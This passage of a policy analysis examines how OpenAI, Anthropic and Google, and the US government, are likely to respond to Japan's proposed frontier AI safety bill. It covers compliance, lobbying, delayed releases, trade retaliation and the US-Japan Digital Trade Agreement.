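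The companies also disagree about outside testing in the United States. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the proposal. Japan should therefore not expect the American developers to lobby together.

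### How they have behaved under foreign rules

OpenAI withdrew its best-known threat to leave a market after two days. On 24 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI law but would stop operating there if it could not. On 26 May he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. Time magazine reported the following month that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, and the final law did not treat them that way. The private lobbying was probably more useful to OpenAI than the threat, although many other companies wanted the same outcome.

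After the Italian order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy earlier that spring, the company quickly made changes to get its Italian users back. Italy's privacy regulator still fined it 15 million euros in December 2024 over its handling of personal data. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers a recognized way to meet their legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Google signed although it had complained that the EU's rules might slow down approvals and expose trade secrets. The similar concerns it raised in Tokyo therefore do not mean that it will refuse to comply.

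California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. All three companies publish such documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law.

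The companies have also released some products later in Europe than in Japan:

| Product | Japan | First EU countries |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's first chatbot | May 2023 | July 2023 |
| Claude's consumer website | October 2023 | May 2024 |
| AI Overviews, Google's AI summaries of search results | August 2024 | March 2025 |
| Sora, OpenAI's first video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 |

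The delays lasted between about two and seven months. The companies rarely explained them fully, but in Bard's case the Irish privacy regulator said in June 2023 that Google had not yet given it enough information. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, after all of these products had come out. The table therefore better supports the claim that developers will delay a release while a regulator's questions remain open than the claim that they will delay one over a duty to report accidents.

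### Complying with documents they already have

The companies could comply most cheaply by sending Japan the documents they already write for the EU and California. A developer that follows the EU code has to assess each of its most capable models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and give the results to the EU's AI Office. It could translate much of that report and add a few pages about Japan.

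Incident reports would be nearly as easy to reuse. Under the EU code, a developer must make a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that already has staff on call to meet a two-day deadline could meet a similar one in Japan with little extra work.

All three have strong commercial reasons to do this. Japan is one of the world's five largest economies, and its use of generative AI is still growing fast. In February 2025 SoftBank said it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's technology across its companies. A public quarrel with the government could endanger some of that spending, which is nearly 5,000 times the reported maximum fine. Google announced in 2022 that it would invest 100 billion yen in Japan by 2024, and in 2023 it opened a data centre near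 Tokyo that it could not easily move.

Anthropic has less history in Japan but wants to grow there. On 14 October 2026, its Japanese arm marked its first anniversary by promising to "broaden" and "deepen" its business in the coming year, according to DeveloperZine's *Anthropic Japan設立から1年、サイバーセキュリティとフィジカルAIにおける日本での取り組みを推進*. The event emphasized cybersecurity and physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark attended, a day after meeting the governing party. Because Anthropic is trying to sell cybersecurity to Japanese banks, it would probably find it hard to ignore the Cabinet Office's questions about cyberattacks.

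If the companies took this course, their Japanese safety reports would appear soon after the European and Californian ones and contain largely the same tests. A stronger sign of compliance would be material that the other governments had not requested, such as tests of how well a model resists misuse in Japanese. If AISI kept asking for such tests and received only translations of the existing reports, the companies would be obeying the reporting rule but giving Japan little that it could not have read elsewhere.

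### Lobbying over thresholds and trade secrets

Lobbying is likely to achieve the most for the effort while the bill is unfinished, and it carries almost no risk. The companies are unlikely to escape the law by seeking a higher capability threshold, because any threshold that excluded their best models would make the law pointless. They have more to gain from influencing the definition of a serious incident and the deadline for reporting one, and from securing a rule that Japan will accept foreign evaluations.

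They also have reasons to want the law to cover their competitors. Google has asked for open-weight models to be held to the same standards, which could bring Chinese developers such as DeepSeek under the law. But Google and OpenAI also publish some open-weight models, and a broad rule could make them responsible for copies they no longer control. Anthropic does not have this problem because it keeps its Claude models closed.

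The draft outline says only that the government will consider how to protect trade secrets. A company would rather the statute limit how its reports are shared and stored. It might also ask to show officials its most sensitive documents at its Tokyo office instead of handing over copies. Japan could reasonably agree to that for the details of a safeguard, but not for an incident report, which AISI may need to compare with other attacks months later.

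Companies will probably keep lobbying after the Diet votes. If ministers set the thresholds by cabinet order, Japan's Administrative Procedure Act will normally require them to allow at least 30 days for public comment. That would give companies another chance to argue over the thresholds, with less public attention than a bill receives.

The clearest evidence would be changes between the outline and the bill that the cabinet adopts. For example, the drafters might limit incident reports to damage that has already happened in Japan, as Google requested. That would not prove that Google caused the change, but published comments and meeting records would help to show whether it did.

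### Why a willing company might refuse a request

A company may support the law and still consider a particular request dangerous or illegal. The first difficulty is confidentiality, because a developer's contracts with business customers often limit what it can disclose about them, and American privacy law may protect ordinary users' conversations. In the United States, OpenAI cited users' privacy when it resisted an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in the New York Times' copyright case against it. A federal judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI would probably resist a broad Japanese demand for conversations too.

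Companies also worry about lawsuits, because what they tell the Cabinet Office could later help an injured customer sue them in the United States. If a company voluntarily gives a government its lawyers' confidential advice, American courts often find that it has given up the right to keep that advice secret. They are more forgiving when the company had to hand it over. A careful general counsel might therefore refuse an informal request and ask for a binding one, which would look uncooperative but would be different from hiding the facts.

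Security can be an even better reason to refuse. Suppose AISI asked for every method that had got past Claude's defences against cyberattacks. The list would help AISI judge the defences, but a hacker who stole it would learn how to defeat them. Anthropic could instead offer the number of successful attempts, a general description of each, and a supervised demonstration. Japan could offer some reassurance, because a law in force since May 2025 lets the government vet people who handle sensitive economic security information. But the vetting system covers only information the government has formally designated.

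US restrictions can prevent a company from cooperating fully with Japan, even if it wants to. Anthropic developed a filter for dangerous nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. US law makes some information about weapon design secret regardless of who discovers it. If Japan asked exactly which questions the filter had to block, Anthropic might be unable to answer in full without US permission, even though nuclear weapons are one of the dangers Japan's bill is meant to address.

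Access to models can also depend on the US government. InternetUA's *Після обмежень Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico article from June, reported that the US government had in effect halted the release of Claude Fable 5, and that OpenAI was limiting access to its GPT-5.6 models while it negotiated their launch with the administration. Had AISI demanded either company's newest model that month, the company might have had to wait even if it wanted to agree. Japan's law could allow for this by requiring a company to state which foreign rule prevents it from answering and what it can offer instead. Otherwise companies could easily use US restrictions as an excuse that would be hard to check.

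### Contesting an order

The companies have little reason to go to court over a fine of 100 million yen alone, but they have more reason to challenge the order behind it. An order to retrain a model or weaken its hacking abilities could affect customers everywhere, because developers generally prefer not to maintain a separate model for each country. If a company accepted such an order in Japan, other governments might also copy it.

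Google has complied with regulators while challenging them in court. In July 2018 the European Commission fined it 4.34 billion euros for using its Android phone system to favour its own search engine. Google appealed, but in October it also changed its licences so that European phone makers could take its app store without its search and browser apps. Anthropic, though it sells to government, has sued the US government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

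In Japan, a company normally has six months to ask a court to cancel an administrative order. The court can suspend the order in the meantime only if it finds an urgent need to prevent serious harm. A developer might meet that test if the order would make it hand over secrets, because winning the case later would not make them secret again. Suspension would be harder to justify if the order only required better checks on suspicious customers.

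The first sign of resistance might come before any lawsuit, if a company rejected a recommendation and published its reasons. A request to suspend an order would be a stronger sign. Repeatedly failing to answer without going to court would be stronger still, because it would suggest defiance rather than legal disagreement. Officials will probably face at least one serious challenge if they use the power often. But they may prefer to settle most disputes by negotiation, because there are so few designated companies and those companies have capable lawyers.

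### Delaying or withholding models

The companies are unlikely to leave Japan, because the rules are milder than those they accept in Europe and their Japanese customers' business is worth far more than the fine. They are more likely to delay a release there, particularly of a model with strong hacking abilities. If Japan required AISI to test such a model before release and the testing took three months, a company might launch elsewhere first. Companies would have little reason to wait if they only had to report accidents after release.

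A developer's duties would also depend on how officials count users. If they counted users separately for each model, a developer could avoid the duties by offering a restricted model to only a dozen banks. This would give the company a reason to limit access to a dangerous model in Japan, which might be good for security but bad for a hospital that wanted to use it for defence. If the government designated the whole company, withholding one model would do much less to reduce its duties.

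A late release in Japan would not prove that the law caused the delay. Japanese banks waited for Mythos in the spring of 2026, when Japan had no penalties. A better test would be to compare Japan with South Korea and Britain. If several models released after the law came into force reached those countries on the same day as the United States but did not reach Japan that day, the law would be the most likely explanation. Features missing only from the Japanese version would also suggest that the law was responsible, especially if the company restored them after AISI finished its tests.

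## How the US government is likely to respond

The US government does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill outline in the week after 27 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* quotes no American official. The Trump administration usually opposes foreign rules that fall mainly on American technology companies. But this bill is mild and addresses dangers that the administration has begun to take seriously, so the administration seems more likely to try quietly to narrow it than to start a trade fight.

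### The record on foreign digital rules

In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. Later that month President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. On 25 August he threatened substantial extra tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against any country that kept such taxes or rules. He also complained that these rules spared China's largest technology companies.

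Some governments gave way to US pressure, including Canada, which dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it in June 2025. The EU resisted more. It fined Google 2.95 billion euros that September over its advertising business, and Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation. In December US officials named European companies, including SAP and Spotify, that could face restrictions in the US.

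South Korea promised in November 2025 that its rules for online platforms would not discriminate against American companies, but the complaints continued. In January 2026, American investors in the online retailer Coupang asked the US Trade Representative (USTR), the office that runs American trade policy, to investigate how Korea was treating the company after a huge data breach. According to SemiWiki's *Washington also targets Korea’s Online Platform Act and other non-tariff barriers* (2026), USTR criticized Korea's platform bill and its purchasing of AI infrastructure in March, even though Korea had promised to invest $350 billion in the United States. The Coupang dispute is the closest to what Japan might face, because it began with officials investigating an American company after a security failure.

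Giardini (2025) found in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* that the pressure was having an effect. Several governments had made formal commitments on digital policy in their tariff deals, and Giardini thought these were only the most visible part of that effect.

Japan has already had one such dispute with the US, over its smartphone competition law. In October 2025, Smith and Estes (2025), two Republican members of Congress, urged Trump to raise the law with Japan's prime minister. They expected Japan to apply it in the "same extortionate fashion" as the EU's equivalent. According to Public Citizen, an American consumer group, the US Trade Representative's annual report on foreign trade barriers has listed digital competition laws and proposals from nine jurisdictions, including Japan's law. The technology lobby CCIA (2026) welcomed the 2026 edition's attention to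 digital barriers in Japan and elsewhere.

Japan brought the law fully into force on schedule anyway, and the United States does not appear to have imposed any tariff because of it. The law covers only American companies and their subsidiaries, and it threatens a valuable source of their income. CSIS's *Starting Up the Competition* estimates that app developers can now avoid commissions of 15–30% on in-app purchases. An AI law that involves requests for incident reports and a fine of about $628,000 gives the US government much less reason to object.

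### Which tariffs Trump could still use

When Trump made his August 2025 threat, he was imposing tariffs under an emergency-powers law that required no investigation. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorize tariffs. Trump then turned to other trade laws (Wiseman 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*).

| Legal power | Position in December 2026 | Use against a Japanese AI law |
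|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The Supreme Court has ruled out tariffs under it | None |
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | Trump's 10% global duty reached its 150-day limit on 24 July | Poor, because it is temporary and meant for general trade imbalances |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | In use | Best suited, but requires an investigation |
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | In use for cars, metals, medicines and other goods | Indirect, by raising duties on Japanese products |
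| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | Still on the statute book | Possible if Trump found that Japan discriminated against American commerce |

Section 301 covers countries that break a trade agreement with the United States or treat American commerce in an unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory way, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *日本企業のための米国ニュースレター* explains. On 25 November, two days before the working group presented the bill outline, USTR (2026) determined under Section 301 that 14 economies, including Japan, had manufacturing policies that created excess capacity and burdened American commerce.

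USTR proposed a tariff on Japanese goods of up to 15%, including the normal customs duty. The proposal excludes cars, steel, semiconductors and other goods already subject to Section 232 tariffs, according to 日本時事新聞's *米USTR、日本製品に最大15％の関税案 通商法301条で「過剰生産」と判定* (2026). USTR is accepting comments until 5 January 2027. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that no tariff will take effect until after a hearing on 25 January.

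These tariffs are unrelated to AI, but USTR will be deciding Japan's rate while Japanese officials are drafting the AI bill. The proposed headline rates for the 14 economies run from 20% to 40%, and Japan would pay less only because USTR has chosen to respect the limit in Japan's 2025 trade deal. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said of these limits, "We're sticking to that." Japan could therefore lose a favourable rate. It could also lose its 15% rate on medicines, which generally face a 100% tariff.

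A separate Section 301 case against the AI law would take longer. USTR opened the excess-capacity investigation on 11 March and announced its findings more than eight months later, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). At that pace, a case opened in March 2027 would produce findings in late November, possibly months after the Diet had passed the bill. But Trump could threaten a tariff at any time, and as Canada showed, a threat can be enough. In January 2026 he threatened to raise tariffs on South Korea from 15% to 25% because its parliament had been slow to approve a trade deal with the US.

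New tariffs would also be unpopular in the United States. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken after the Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections, 62% of respondents supported efforts to repeal Trump's tariffs, but he still proposed the new ones.

### The Digital Trade Agreement

The United States might argue that the bill breaks the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement, which the two governments signed on 7 October 2019. The agreement took effect in 2020 without formal action by Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Japan Trade Agreements and Negotiations* (2024). Japan had agreed to the talks partly because of a possible US tariff on Japanese cars. The agreement's full text is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agreement Between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* (2019).

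Article 17 bars each country from demanding the source code (the instructions that programmers write) of software owned by the other's companies, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling or using the software. Japan would break this rule if it made every designated provider submit its training code before launching a model. The duties reported so far seem compatible with the rule, because incident reports and safety-test results are not source code.

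Model weights are harder to classify. A competitor would value them more than almost anything else a developer owns, but they are numbers produced by training, not written instructions. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" and protects it only when it is expressed in source code, so Article 17, read literally, doesn't cover weights. The US government could reply that the negotiators meant to protect a company's core technology. Japan can mostly avoid the argument, because AISI can learn a great deal about a model by sending it questions, without holding a copy.

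Article 17 also has an exception that is well suited to the Japanese bill. A regulator may require a company to preserve source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action. Japanese officials could cite the hypothetical attack on the Osaka hospital to demand the code of the filter that should have stopped the attacker, but not to collect the code of every chatbot on sale.

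The exception applies only if there are safeguards against unauthorized disclosure, and under a footnote, handing over the code must not damage its trade secret status. To rely on the exception safely, Japan should write such safeguards into the law.

Article 8 forbids either country from treating the other's digital products less favourably than similar products from anywhere else. Digital products include computer programs and text that are made for commercial sale and can be sent electronically. An AI app fits this definition, although Japan might argue that a chatbot running on American servers is a service rather than a product.

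The bill's two tests, capability and use in Japan, apply to companies of every nationality. American companies would probably be the main ones to meet them, but that alone is weak evidence of discrimination because American companies also make most of the strongest models. DeepSeek could create a more serious problem because its users in Japan would be hard to count. If Japan designated OpenAI but not DeepSeek for that reason, it would treat an American company worse than a Chinese competitor. The agreement expressly includes products from third countries in this comparison, and Trump complained in August 2025 that foreign digital rules treat American companies worse than Chinese ones.

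Several other articles limit how Japan could strengthen the bill:

| Article | Rule | Consequence for the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Excludes government procurement | Japan could make cooperation a condition of government contracts without breaking this agreement |
| 11 | Protects cross-border transfers of business data, with an exception for necessary public policy measures | An order to cut off a chatbot would need a strong justification and go no further than necessary |
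| 12 | Bars requirements to use local servers as a condition of doing business | Japan could require a domestic representative, but not that a developer keep all its users' conversations on servers in Japan |
| 18 | Limits online services' liability for information that others create | A chatbot helps create its answers, so its developer would have little protection |
| 19 | Commits both countries to try to use risk-based cybersecurity measures | A duty to manage risks fits better than a detailed list of technical requirements |

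Even if a provision of the bill conflicted with one of these rules, Japan could invoke the security exception in Article 4, which lets a country apply measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Preventing attacks on power stations and the spread of biological weapons plainly concerns national security. The wording leaves much of the judgement to Japan, and American lawyers would find it awkward to argue otherwise, because the United States has long insisted at the World Trade Organization that similar wording lets a country decide for itself. Japan's argument would be weaker if it used the exception to defend a rule that mainly helped Japanese companies.

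The agreement has no dispute procedure, so neither government can take the other before a panel, and OpenAI and Anthropic can't use it to sue Japan. Either government can end the agreement with four months' notice, but the US government would then lose the source code protection it wanted. The agreement would be more useful to USTR as evidence in a Section 301 case, since breaking a trade agreement is one of the grounds for action.

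### The 2025 deals and Japan's dependence on the alliance

In its 2025 trade deal with the United States, Japan promised to invest $550 billion there, buy American aircraft and defence equipment, and make it easier to approve American cars, according to Mondaq's *The US-Japan Agreement*. The White House's published terms contain no promise about AI regulation. But the deal is a framework that the administration wants to develop further, according to Mondaq's *USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda*. Negotiators could add a clause on digital rules, as other countries have accepted in their deals.

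The two governments also signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in October 2025. The deal supports pro-innovation AI policies and cooperation between Japan's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is a statement of intentions, so it does not commit Japan to a particular kind of AI law. American officials could still cite the innovation language against the bill, and Japanese officials could answer that AISI needs better information from developers to do its part in that cooperation.

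Japan has to consider its defence as well as trade. It relies on the United States for protection under a 1960 treaty, and more than 50,000 American military personnel are based there. In April 2025 Trump listed the cost of military support alongside tariffs as a subject for talks with Japan, so the Japanese government cannot assume that he will keep the two separate. Relying on American protection can make Japanese officials cautious about fining a US AI company, even if nobody threatens to withdraw troops.

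The US government can also restrict Japan's access to American AI. On 12 June 2026 it issued a directive restricting access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which it lifted at the end of the month. Foreign commentators began to worry about an American "kill switch", and in July Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to play down such talk. *US-Japan Technology Prosperity Deal* (2026), a paper by BSA, a software lobby whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, then asked the State Department for a mutual commitment not to interrupt access to commercial technology.

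BSA's proposal would limit only what each government does to its own companies. The United States would promise not to stop OpenAI from serving Japan, except to deal with a specific security threat, but Japan could still order OpenAI to improve its safeguards. The proposal also suggests why the US government might hesitate to cut off Japan's access to American AI over a request for safety information. Doing so would give every other ally a reason to look for alternatives.

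Those alternatives would be expensive. BSA cites an estimate by Oxford Economics and the AI Economy Institute that a wholly Japanese-owned set of AI technology would cost $149.7 billion to build, and that requiring it would lose Japan $58.2 billion in economic gains by 2035. This is the most extreme case the study considered, and BSA, which lobbies for American software companies, has an interest in quoting it. But Japan also has some bargaining power. Its companies have invested more than $800 billion in the United States, supporting close to a million jobs, and American industry needs Japanese robots and chipmaking machines.

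### The American government's own concerns about AI

In 2026 the administration began to treat advanced AI as a security problem. In mid-April the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to an emergency meeting about the AI model Mythos. According to 蕃新聞's *美國AI監管政策拉鋸戰開打* (2026), the model had helped find more than 10,000 serious software flaws.

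Officials drafted an executive order requiring the government to review new models for 90 days. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, saying he disliked parts of the order. After talks with the industry, the version issued on 2 June made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the order's balance, but some cybersecurity experts doubted that a voluntary system could hold companies to account.

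The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days later. The US government would struggle to argue that Japan has no legitimate reason to ask about these models when it had just held them back on security grounds itself. But the June order also shows how strongly the administration resists compulsory duties. The administration could accept Japan's concern about cyberattacks and still object to inspections and criminal penalties.

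Members of Congress have proposed much stronger rules. Two days after the order, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The comparison with Japan's bill is striking:

| | Japan's bill | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Providers of highly capable AI with enough users in Japan | Large developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
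| Serious incidents | Must report, with no deadline announced | Must report within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger |
| Outside checks | Assessment by AISI and possible inspections | Checks twice a year by verifiers licensed by CAISI |
| Maximum fine | 100 million yen, reportedly for disobeying an order | $1 million a day |

A developer that broke the American rules for a month could owe $30 million, nearly 50 times the reported Japanese maximum. In October Trahan proposed another draft that goes further. It would make a developer liable when its AI injured a third party through conduct that would be negligence, a deliberate wrong or a crime if a person had done it, according to 蕃新聞's *美國聯邦政府 AI 治理加速 立法提案聚焦應用透明與責任釐清* (2026). No reported provision of Japan's bill would give victims a comparable right.

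By early December Congress had not passed any of its proposals for frontier AI. Some states, including California, already impose similar duties, and New York passed its own law for large developers in December 2025. But Trump signed an order that month telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered harmful. Japan's bill looks ordinary to companies that have to follow the state laws, but those laws do not show that the federal government approves of such duties.

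Members of Congress who support inspections of OpenAI by an American agency could still object to inspections by Japanese officials. A federal law requiring American inspections might strengthen that objection, since the administration could say that CAISI was already checking the companies. Japan could benefit from CAISI's work by accepting its results and asking only for what they left out.

### Acceptance, narrowing or retaliation

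| Outcome | What the US government would do | Features of the final bill that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Make no serious complaint, and perhaps share test results | A narrow definition of serious incidents, strict secrecy rules, and recognition of American reports and tests |
| Negotiated narrowing | Ask Japan to limit or delay particular duties | Broad inspection powers, vague thresholds, or a duty to test models before release |
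| Trade retaliation | Threaten or impose tariffs, or open a Section 301 case | Fines based on worldwide turnover, general demands for source code, or exemptions that leave mainly American companies covered |

Of the three responses, the US government is most likely to negotiate a narrower bill. This would require little of it, and Japan has left so much undecided that it could make concessions without giving up the bill. Japanese ministers could, for example, agree to use inspections only after a serious incident, or let CAISI and AISI share the testing of new models. They could present either change as the alignment with foreign rules that the working group already wanted, so outsiders might never learn that the US government had asked for it.

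Testing before release is probably the feature American officials would try hardest to change. If AISI had to approve a model before it went on sale in Japan, Japanese officials might want access to it during the American government's 30-day review. The administration would be unlikely to welcome that while it was still deciding whether to restrict the model. Open-weight models could cause another disagreement, because the American review does not cover them, as クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外* (2026) reported. If Japan's law covered them, it would be stricter than American policy for developers that publish their models, but exempting them would help DeepSeek.

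The US government could also plausibly accept the bill without changes, especially if it stays close to the outline. Anthropic has told Japan that it supports incident reporting, and OpenAI has asked California for stricter rules on incidents. It would be strange for the US government to start a trade dispute to protect these companies from duties they have endorsed. Google might want more help, but it would have to explain why Japan's bill was less acceptable than the EU rules it already follows.

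The US government is unlikely to retaliate against the bill as outlined. Retaliation would harm relations with an important ally and raise prices for American customers, over a fine that the companies could earn back in minutes. It would be much more likely if the Diet replaced that fine with a percentage of worldwide turnover, which would make the law more effective but also more like the European laws that Trump has attacked.

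USTR's next report on trade barriers will be an early sign of the US response. The report is due by 31 March each year (USTR, 2026), and the Diet could be debating the bill by then. If the report lists the bill, Japan can expect US pressure to change it, though the smartphone law shows that being listed does not always lead to a tariff.

The risk of a strong US reaction may be greater when Japan first uses its powers than when it passes the law. Trump's threat over Google in September 2025 followed a specific fine, imposed under competition rules the EU had written years earlier. An American president might likewise ignore a Japanese AI law for years, then object strongly if Tokyo police arrested an American executive for disobeying an order.
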